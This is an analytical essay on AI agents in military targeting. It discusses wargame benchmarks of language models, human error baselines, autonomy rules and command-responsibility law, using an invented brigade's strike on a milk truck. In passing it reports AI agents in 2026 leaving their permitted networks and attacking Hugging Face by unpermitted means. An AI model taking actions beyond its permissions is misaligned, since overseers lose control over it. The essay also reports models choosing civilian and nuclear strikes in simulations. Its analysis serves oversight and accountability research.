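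An enemy makes the problem worse by changing which cases the system meets, because the calculation assumes that tomorrow's trucks come from the same population as those in the test. Once the artillery unit learns that trucks attract strikes and vans do not, it will move shells in vans. It could also park an empty ammunition truck beside the dairy. Directive 3000.09 requires tests against opponents who adapt, which helps, but testers can only simulate the opponents they think of. The agents that left their permitted networks in 2026 went outside the conditions their testers had assumed even without an enemy.

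### Simulated wars

Drinkall's *Red Lines and Grey Zones* (October 2025) is one of the few attempts to measure whom language models would attack. In each simulation, a single model played all six countries in a fictional 14-turn air conflict, and each country could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military targets, dual-use objects such as bridges and power plants, and civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall based the casualty figure for each civilian or dual-use target on the average of three real attacks, and the figures ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

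The models chose civilian targets at very different rates but struck dual-use objects, which a force may sometimes lawfully attack, at similar rates, averaging between 14.8 and 17.4 strikes per simulation. The setting (the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East) mattered much less than the model.

The figures also suggest that the civilian strikes came in clusters. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 per simulation. If the strikes had been independent, about 97% of its simulations would have contained at least one, but only 67% did. Gemini averaged 0.90, so about 59% of its simulations would have contained at least one, but only 17% did. In the simulations where a model hit any civilian target, it hit about five on average. One strike may have made the next more likely, perhaps because the other countries retaliated. An average per step would hide this pattern.

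The results may not apply well to a real staff. Each model ran in only 30 simulations, so even if one had never chosen a civilian target, we could conclude only that its breach rate was probably below 10%. Drinkall accepts that the models may have been more aggressive because half the options on the menu were strikes. The menu also labelled the targets, so the simulations tested whether a model would choose to strike a "civilian hospital", not whether it would mistake a milk truck for an ammunition truck. They are more relevant to software that drafts courses of action, such as Thunderforge, than to software that sorts evidence.

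### Newer tests

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 battle scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed, and measured how often each model's recommendation respected the legal constraints in the scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 92.0%, and Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did worst, at 31.0%. If each of the brigade's twelve vehicles raised one such legal question and an agent respected the law 92% of the time, only about 37% of lists would be entirely lawful.

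Models broke the law mostly because they failed to notice that a rule applied, which resembles the dairy problem. Compressing Llama-3.2-3B to save memory cut its score from 31.0% to 7.5%, so testers have to examine the exact version a unit will carry. The three commercial models all refused scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any from the former Soviet region, where the violence was comparable, so refusing to answer was not a sign of good judgment.

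The scoring weakens these results. Military lawyers wrote the checklists, but three of the nine tested models applied them, and these may miss the same problems as the models they scored. Li and colleagues could check only the open models for memorized history, so the commercial models may have memorized some of the battles.

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, asking every version of each question five times. In the scenarios about escalating a crisis, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in some runs and something milder in others. A tester who runs each case once may therefore record a pass when the next run would have failed.

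Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers. Nuclear choices also varied with the state making the decision. Averaged across the models, the share of nuclear answers was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because the two states may have different strategies.

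In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. The models sometimes reduced the violence, but none gave way or withdrew. Military tests should therefore include many cases in which the right answer is to stop, as humanitarian law often requires.

These tests measured what models would choose to do in a war. The brigade needs to know how often its agent gets facts wrong, and none of the tests checked whether an agent given raw reports listed the right trucks.

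### How well people do

Claiming that an agent errs less than people requires knowing the human error rate. Drinkall identifies the lack of this baseline as a gap. Jensen and colleagues also lack one, and explain that experts disagree so much that they would have had to question a wide range of them to establish it.

The little evidence available suggests that people are not very accurate. If soldiers identify 84% of tanks correctly, and do as well with each of the brigade's twelve vehicles, they would get all twelve right only 12% of the time. Human performance could not then justify requiring 99.83% accuracy from an agent. But that estimate is for soldiers looking at one image, whereas a staff may have a day to check its sources. Wes Bryant, who was the senior adviser on targeting at the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians until last year, told The Intercept (2026) that relying on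 outdated imagery was common and that imagery should be only the start of the work. The human baseline therefore depends on whether one measures the prescribed procedure or what staffs actually do.

Direct comparisons of language models with people are rare. Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China wargame in which language models could be more aggressive than national-security experts facing the same choices. No public source seems to measure how often a human staff puts a wrong vehicle on a target list. Such a study is possible but would have to be large. If staffs were wrong about 5% of vehicles and an agent about 3%, researchers would need to test each on roughly 1,500 vehicles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance.

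Proportionality poses a deeper difficulty. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* describes a survey of 289 academic experts, 234 American and Israeli officers and 960 US citizens, who read two wartime scenarios and judged how many civilian casualties would be acceptable. The experts disagreed among themselves, as did the officers, and Israeli officers tolerated fewer casualties than American ones. According to the study itself, *Unreliable Protection* (2020), the experts' and officers' answers responded well to the factors that ought to matter, and better than the public's did.

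Without an agreed answer, nobody can calculate an error rate, so no number of trials could prove that an agent judges proportionality better than people do. The finding also complicates the case for requiring human involvement. If one officer would judge a strike lawful and another would judge it excessive, the outcome depends on who is on duty. *In Bello Proportionality*, a later article on the study, concludes that the disagreement casts serious doubt on the experts' ability to give practical guidance.

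Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the institute, thinks that applying the principle should focus on how a force reaches its decision and how it investigates afterwards. Testers could adopt this approach by checking whether an agent reported the farmhouse, counted the people in it and offered a smaller munition, although they cannot score whether eight deaths were too many. Someone would still have to make that judgment, and defenders of human involvement can argue that a contestable decision about killing should belong to a person who has to defend it.

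Comparing the agent with the staff may also be the wrong test, because most forces would have people review the agent's list, and reviewers miss many errors, especially omissions. A fair trial would compare the agent alone, the staff alone and the staff with the agent, all on the same vehicles.

### Rules that combine the two

Annett and Giordano propose a mixed rule that would give software more latitude in gathering intelligence and classifying sensor data, but require immediate human evaluation and approval for designating and engaging targets. They accept that this takes more time and argue that the delay improves discernment. This division has the same weakness as Scale AI's grading by function, because the brigade's early sorting of sightings would count as intelligence work and so get more latitude.

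The choice could instead depend on each step's worst consequence, whether anyone can reverse the step, and the evidence that the agent does it well. The table applies this rule to some of the invented brigade's steps.

| Step | Worst result | Can anyone undo it? | Evidence that would let the agent act alone | What a person does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a drone for another image | Wasted flying time | Yes, by sending it elsewhere | A few dozen good runs | Reads the log afterwards |
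| Discard a truck | The guns keep their supplies | Yes, if the staff keeps the discards | Repeated samples with few mistakes | Checks a random sample of discards |
| Match a truck to an earlier sighting | A strike on the wrong vehicle | Only until the strike | About 1,750 varied, failure-free trials, or a clear win over analysts on the same images | Checks every match behind a listed vehicle until then |
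| Decide that a truck carries ammunition | A strike on civilians | Only until the strike | Possible in principle, but the staff rarely learns what a truck carried | Decides each time |
| Judge whether the expected harm is excessive | Unlawful deaths | Only until the strike | None, since experts do not agree on the answer | Decides each time |

Under this rule, test evidence can justify letting the agent do the first three steps without a person. It could one day do the same for the judgment about ammunition, if a force found a reliable way to check whether that judgment was correct. People who object on grounds of dignity would still want a person to look at each vehicle that has a driver. Evidence can improve the information a person uses to judge proportionality, but it cannot replace the person.

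The staff could collect much of the evidence by running the agent alongside its analysts for some weeks without acting on the agent's lists. Both would judge the same trucks, and later footage or captured documents would sometimes show which was right. The staff could then estimate the analysts' accuracy as well as the agent's, but the sample would be skewed because a force learns most about the trucks it chose to follow.

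Any permission the agent earns in trials should lapse when the trial conditions no longer hold. If the brigade had stopped checking matches after summer trials, it would resume checking at the first snowfall, when it received a new model, or when the enemy changed its vehicles.

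## Who answers when a delegated action breaks the law

Suppose the invented brigade used its original procedure, in which one officer approved a finished list of twelve vehicles. A crew then struck the seventh vehicle, a truck that was collecting milk, and killed the driver and two people in the farmhouse. Nobody on the staff meant to hit a civilian, and no court can punish the software that identified the truck as carrying ammunition.

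Lawyers disagree about whether command responsibility, a superior's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, can apply to software. It seems a natural fit because it already makes commanders answer for acts they did not carry out, but courts developed it for soldiers.

### How the doctrine developed

A commander who orders a crime is directly liable for it. The ICRC fact sheet *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act* treats command responsibility as a separate, indirect form of liability, in which the commander is at fault for failing to act.

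The modern doctrine of command responsibility goes back to the trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops killed thousands of civilians in the Philippines near the end of the Second World War. An American military commission convicted him in 1945 for failing to control them, although his lawyers argued that the American advance had cut him off from many of his units. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (Zamani, 2025) calls the trial a turning point because it made a commander answerable for what he had failed to prevent.

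Additional Protocol I (1977) put command responsibility into a treaty. Under Article 86, superiors are liable if they knew, or "had information which should have enabled them to conclude", that a subordinate was committing or about to commit a breach, and did not take all feasible measures to stop it. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them. The ICRC regards a very similar rule as customary law, which would bind the United States even though it never ratified the Protocol.

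Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), is more detailed. It makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under the commander's effective control if:

- the commander knew, or should have known, that they were committing or about to commit the crimes;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress the crimes, or to report them for investigation; and
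- the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

The meaning of "effective control" comes largely from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. In a case over the murder and torture of Serb prisoners at the Čelebići camp in Bosnia, the tribunal convicted Zdravko Mucić, who ran the camp in practice, and acquitted Zejnil Delalić, who coordinated local forces but did not command the camp. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, explain that a superior must have "the material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct". Formal rank creates a presumption of control that evidence can rebut, and influence, however strong, is not enough.

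The Bemba case concerned the measures a commander must take. Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese militia whose fighters murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic. The ICC convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years, but its appeals judges acquitted him two years later by three votes to two, according to ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question*.

The ICC majority held that commanders need not use every measure they can think of, and that courts cannot blame them for lacking a power. Judges must state what the commander should have done in the particular case, given what the commander knew or should have known at the time. The ruling remains controversial, and Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* sides with the dissenting judges against part of the majority's reasoning, including its claim that Bemba's motives had distracted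 the trial court.

### Testing an agent against the doctrine

A commander can restrict an agent, replace it or switch it off, and so seems to have more control over it than over any platoon. But the brigade's officer never saw the thirty choices, so much of that control was theoretical. The Čelebići test also requires the ability to punish, and punishing software makes no sense.

American policy also suggests that an agent cannot be a subordinate. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI in national security, defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control. The Australian military doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues quote lists responsibility, authority and accountability as attributes of a commander. A staff can give an agent access and permissions that resemble authority, but the agent faces no consequences if it misuses them.

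The knowledge requirement is stricter at the ICC than at the earlier tribunals. Those tribunals asked whether the commander had some information that gave notice of the crimes, while the ICC's "should have known" standard also requires commanders to seek out such information. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a commander therefore cannot plead ignorance of the technology, and must question a system's output instead of treating it as ready to act on. They accept that a commander may not know enough if reports arrive too fast or in a form that nobody can understand. The brigade commander's difficulty is different, because the commander needed to know about an error, which is not necessarily a crime.

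The duty to take necessary and reasonable measures is the easiest part to apply. Buchan and Tsagourias would have commanders make sure the system has been tested, limit where and when it works, and give it a list of protected targets. Commanders who let updates install automatically must allow only kinds that cannot weaken the system's compliance with the law. If a flaw causes harm, they must have it repaired or withdraw the system. If a weapon is loose in a closed enemy network and nobody can reach it, they may even have to warn the enemy. After Bemba, a prosecutor would have to show that a particular measure was within the commander's power. A brigade commander can insist on two sources for every vehicle but probably cannot retrain the model.

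The requirement that a subordinate committed a crime is the hardest to meet. A war crime normally needs a guilty mind as well as a prohibited act. The crew and the officer honestly believed that the truck carried shells, and courts do not recognize the agent as having a mind. Although three civilians died, on the usual reading no subordinate committed a crime that the commander failed to prevent.

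The doctrine works normally if a person uses the agent to commit the crime. Suppose the officer had read the informant's report, realized that the truck was carrying milk and approved the strike to keep the list at twelve. The officer would be a human subordinate with a guilty mind, and investigators could ask what the commander knew about this habit.

### Whether to extend the doctrine to software

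Buchan and Tsagourias favour extending command responsibility to autonomous cyber weapons, software that can choose targets inside a network. They compare this software to soldiers because both work within a system of command that limits their independent decisions. Commanders control soldiers through people and institutions, and software through technical means. The argument also applies to other agents that act under orders.

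They also argue that software that departs from its instructions has not disobeyed as a soldier would. It is still carrying out the order but processing the information differently, so the departure alone does not show that the commander had lost control. They make an exception for a rogue system that pursues a goal outside its orders. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 do not clearly fit either case, because they seem to have pursued an assigned goal by means nobody had permitted.

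Buchan and Tsagourias get around the missing guilty mind by defining the subordinate's crime by the wrongful act alone. They would hold a commander liable for failing to step in when a mentally impaired soldier kills civilians, even if the soldier has an excuse. They point out that commanders must intervene before a crime is complete, often without knowing who will commit it, so the law cannot expect them to establish anyone's state of mind first. They also suggest that software could itself have the required knowledge or intent. This is much less convincing, because a program can register a target's destruction without understanding that the destruction is wrong.

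The argument depends on what the commander is guilty of. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held commanders responsible for their own neglect, in proportion to the gravity of their subordinates' crimes. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer this view, which can also cover software, since a commander can neglect to control an agent as well as a soldier. But Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for" the crimes of their forces. *New court, same division* concludes that current law supports holding commanders responsible for the crimes themselves, although making command responsibility a separate offence could resolve many of the doctrine's tensions.

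*A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023) argues against extending command responsibility, also called superior responsibility, to autonomous weapons. It argues that the doctrine presupposes a relationship between individuals, that controlling a weapon differs from commanding a person, and that the doctrine requires a punishable subordinate who committed every element of a crime.

The extension would also change how the law treats mistakes by human subordinates. If a human analyst had mistaken the milk truck for an ammunition truck, under the usual reading there would be no crime and therefore no command responsibility. If a wrongful act is enough, and careless ignorance satisfies the knowledge requirement, the commander could be guilty of a war crime because of the analyst's honest mistake. Applying the looser rule only to software would avoid this, but then whether the commander could be charged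 with a war crime over the driver's death would depend on whether software or a person had misread the footage.

The opponents therefore seem right about the law as it stands. Buchan and Tsagourias's argument works better as a proposal for new legislation, preferably creating a separate offence of failing to supervise, with a penalty that matches the neglect. The doctrine is already useful before anything goes wrong. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* recommends it as a guide to a superior's duties of supervision, and *Command Responsibility* (2021) proposes it as a model for defining meaningful human control.

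### When the commander is the one at fault

A commander who uses an agent in order to kill civilians commits the crime directly, regardless of the software's role. The dispute concerns commanders who know an agent may hit civilians and use it anyway.

The ICC generally requires intent and knowledge. In its judgment against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga, it required near certainty that the harm would follow, so consciously accepting a risk, which is recklessness, is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, by contrast, held in the Galić case that reckless attacks on civilians can be wilful. Marta Bo, whose work Zamani summarizes, argues that the ICC's narrow test creates a gap for autonomous weapons, and proposes liability for reckless reliance on opaque systems and for negligent supervision. Another lawyer, Paola Gaeta, would treat the machine as an unwitting intermediary,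 so that a person who controlled the circumstances and foresaw the likely result would be guilty of committing the crime through it.

Repeated use makes the ICC's test harder to apply. Suppose tests show that 5% of the vehicles on the agent's lists are civilian, and the errors are independent. The chance of hitting at least one civilian vehicle in 100 strikes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994

A commander who knows the error rate and orders all 100 strikes is nearly certain to hit civilians. But a court would normally look at each attack separately, and the chance in each is only 5%. Human staffs also make mistakes, so the same arithmetic applies to them, and few people would call every commander of a long campaign a war criminal. A fairer test would be whether the commander knew of an easy way to reduce the error rate and ignored it.

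National military law can cover lesser faults. Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes dereliction of duty, which a service member can commit through simple neglect. Prosecutors do not have to prove that a subordinate committed a crime, so the charge fits the brigade's case well. But they must identify a duty that the accused knew about or reasonably should have known about. If no order required the officer to check discarded evidence, the charge would be hard to prove, which is a practical reason to put such duties in writing.

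Dereliction charges have drawbacks, since the armed forces decide whether to prosecute their own members, and a conviction for neglect may seem an inadequate response to three deaths. The charge still covers some conduct that is wrongful but not a war crime. Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Duty of commanders* also notes that a commander can violate humanitarian law without committing a war crime under the ICC's definitions.

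### Developers, legal advisers and the state

An engineer who knowingly helps to plan an attack on civilians can be an accomplice, but most software errors involve no such knowledge. Buchan and Tsagourias would treat a programmer outside the chain of command as a commander only in very exceptional cases, where the programmer shares control of the operation. Manufacturers and ordinary developers might face claims for damages instead, although American courts give military contractors some protection when the government approved a precise design. That defence may not fit a general-purpose language model well, because the government did not specify how the model should weigh an informant's report.

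NSPM-11 makes it harder to blame the developer for what happens in an operation. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A company that cannot stop its model has no effective control over a strike. It should still have to defend its own decisions about how to train and test the model and what to tell the buyer about its weaknesses.

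Article 82 of the Protocol requires states to make legal advisers available to commanders, but the commander makes the decision. An adviser who knowingly helps to justify an unlawful attack may share the guilt. An adviser who gives poor advice in thirty seconds normally faces professional discipline at most. Investigators should also find out who set that time limit.

A state can be responsible for a violation even when no individual is guilty. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. A similar rule in a Hague Convention of 1907 binds the United States. The officer and the crew belong to the armed forces, so the strike on the dairy truck is the state's act even if software drew up the list. Someone still has to show that the strike broke the law, and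 the most plausible ground is that the staff did not do everything feasible to verify the target.

Victims may find this right hard to use. NSPM-11 creates no rights enforceable against the United States, and Washington has not accepted responsibility for the strike on the school at Minab. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) argues that opaque systems weaken victims' right to a remedy by making it harder to find out what went wrong and whom to pursue. States could agree in advance to pay for wrong strikes without waiting for proof of individual fault. This would help families sooner than a trial, but a rich state might treat the payments as a routine expense.

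### The responsibility gap

Philosophers and lawyers use "responsibility gap" for cases in which a machine causes a harm that seems to call for blame, but nobody meets the conditions for being blamed. Andreas Matthias described the problem in 2004 for machines that learn, because neither their makers nor their users can fully predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. Zamani adds that many people help to build, train and deploy such a system, which dilutes each person's share of the responsibility.

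A common reply is that a person always chose to use the machine. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that reasonable commanders would not deploy a weapon they have not tested or whose behaviour they cannot reliably predict. On this view, unpredictability is evidence against the commander, not an excuse. The argument works well against carelessness, but less well if the staff tested the agent properly, limited it sensibly, and the error at one farm was bad luck.

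Others point out that war has always killed people through honest mistakes, and that the law has never required a culprit for each death. Some of the supposed gap is therefore the ordinary difference between an accident and a crime. But replacing people with software can change how often a death has no culprit. An analyst who ignored the report about the dairy may turn out to have lied, which can be a crime, but if an agent drops the report, there is no such crime to find. This could make agents attractive to a government that wants to avoid war crimes trials.

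Gabriel Hallevy suggests treating certain AI systems as criminally liable, much as the law treats corporations. But a corporation, unlike an AI system, has money and managers it can lose. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that people remain accountable for a language model's output however capable the model becomes, because the model takes no part in the practice of giving and answering for reasons. This rules out blaming the software but does not determine which people should answer. Luciano Floridi proposes strict or risk-based liability for those who design, deploy or supervise AI systems, provided they were aware of foreseeable harm. That standard seems better suited to awarding compensation than to sending people to prison. The ICRC notes that command responsibility is not strict liability.

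Long chains of agents make it harder to find who is responsible. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically. If each agent passes on any request that does not break an explicit rule, a small misunderstanding can travel down the whole chain. They want agents to question ambiguous requests, and for irreversible steps they want stricter "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability or stop and ask for new authority. A court cannot hold software responsible, so in the brigade the agent would have to report any remaining doubts about the list, and a named person would have to accept responsibility for them before the positions go to the crew.

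### The person nearest the mistake

The opposite danger is that the wrong person takes the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies technology, calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the organizations behind it. Her examples include the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts of both focused more on human error than on how the automation had shaped what people could see and do.

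The brigade's officer could easily become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a failure the officer had little control over. The officer signed the list, so the first document an investigator finds has the officer's name on it. That document does not record that the officer had little more than a minute for each vehicle, or that the template left out the farmhouse. The engineers and the commander can both say that a human approved the target. The officer was responsible but lacked the knowledge that the tracing condition for meaningful human control requires.

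Requiring more signatures could make this worse. A second officer who checks the same label and image in the same hurry gives the brigade another person to blame but adds very little judgment to the decision.

The rule from Bemba offers some protection because it limits a commander's duty to measures within the commander's power. An inquiry can apply the same idea to junior officers by asking what each could have changed. The officer could have removed the truck, so may still bear some responsibility. The people who set the pace, bought the software and approved the template had more power over the result and probably deserve more of the blame. An officer who knew that the list was unreliable and signed it anyway cannot pass all the blame upwards, even if ordered to sign.

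Responsibility for a strike rests on the law of war, military law and other policy, and NSPM-11 does not settle how to share it. The memorandum's accountability clause holds commanders and agency heads responsible for obligations on censorship, ideological bias, unlawful surveillance and civil liberties. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) notes that the memorandum sets up no dedicated oversight body or reporting requirement even for these obligations.

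### Records from the brigade

Investigators of the dairy strike need evidence of what each person knew and could do before the crew fired. The table lists what they might find. All the details are invented.

| Question | What investigators find | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the commander know? | An exercise in spring had produced two bread vans labelled as ammunition trucks | The exercise report, with the date and the names of those who read it |
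| What could the commander have known? | The software puts informants' reports last, which the test results state | The test results and the model version they refer to |
| What could the commander have limited? | The commander could have required two sources and a warning about nearby houses, but rejected both to save time | The original order, and the staff's advice with the commander's reply |
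| What did the officer see? | A label and one image, for about 70 seconds | A copy of the screen as it appeared, with times |
| What could the officer do? | Remove a vehicle, but not reopen the search or extend the deadline | Standing orders and the officer's permissions in the software |
| What happened to the dairy report? | The source-weighing sub-agent ranked it last and no later step used it | The full log and the retrieved documents |
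| What did the commander do next? | Ordered a review, but kept using the agent | The review and any order to suspend or restrict the agent |

On these findings, the officer and the crew made an honest mistake, so command responsibility for a war crime would probably fail. The commander is in a worse position, having had notice from the exercise report of the error that killed the driver and turned down two easy precautions. A charge of dereliction looks reasonable, and a court that accepts recklessness as sufficient could go further. If the spring exercise had gone well and the commander had adopted both precautions, the same deaths might lead to no conviction, though the state could still owe compensation.

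The last row matters most for the next strike. If the agent lists another milk truck as a target a week later, the commander can no longer claim surprise. Neither can a new commander who inherits the software and reads the review. Courts have generally refused to hold commanders responsible for crimes committed before they took over. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree with that rule, but even under it, a successor who keeps using a system known to be defective is at fault for what follows.

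The article on The Cove proposes unit procedures that would produce some of these records. At the targeting board, the operator would read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model identifier and any warning about the data's source, and the commander would acknowledge each aloud. When time is short, a signed checklist would replace most of this spoken exchange. A "bias flag" would mark recommendations that come from a recently updated model or rely on data of unknown origin. The flag would require fuller documentation and could trigger a review, but it would not stop a strike.

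A second person would have to authorize strikes above a set level of expected civilian harm. The legal officer would use a script to ask where the data came from, whether Australia's own rules authorize the strike regardless of the standard an ally's software follows, and what the commander would ask with ten more seconds. The answer to the last question could be useful evidence, and if it is "whether anyone lives there", the strike should wait.

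An article in The Cove proposes that after each strike based on an AI recommendation, the unit record the model, its confidence, the evidence used for verification and any flags. A higher headquarters would combine these reviews, which could reveal, for example, that three brigades had each struck a farm vehicle. The article links the scheme to Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I. It also cites the dispute over Israel's Lavender system, arguing that even on the Israeli military's account, the human checks were not documented well enough to withstand independent review.

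These procedures record the moment of decision well, but most of the brigade's mistakes came earlier. The confidence call would have preserved the 70% score but not the informant's report. The unit therefore also needs the agent's log, the discarded evidence, and the commander's intent, written down before the run. Zamani discusses "advance control directives", which set down a commander's legal and operational instructions before deployment, and warns that nobody has shown that software will interpret them reliably. The directives are still useful as evidence of what the commander asked for, even if the software misinterprets them.

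Somebody outside the unit should hold the records, since the people under investigation might delete them. The force should also keep a working copy of the model, with its settings and data. War crimes have no time limit at the ICC, and a case may come to court years after the strike. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, the version that listed the dairy truck could be out of service within weeks. Without a copy, investigators could read that the agent ignored the informant, but they could not rerun the task to test whether a clearer order from the commander would have kept the truck off the list.
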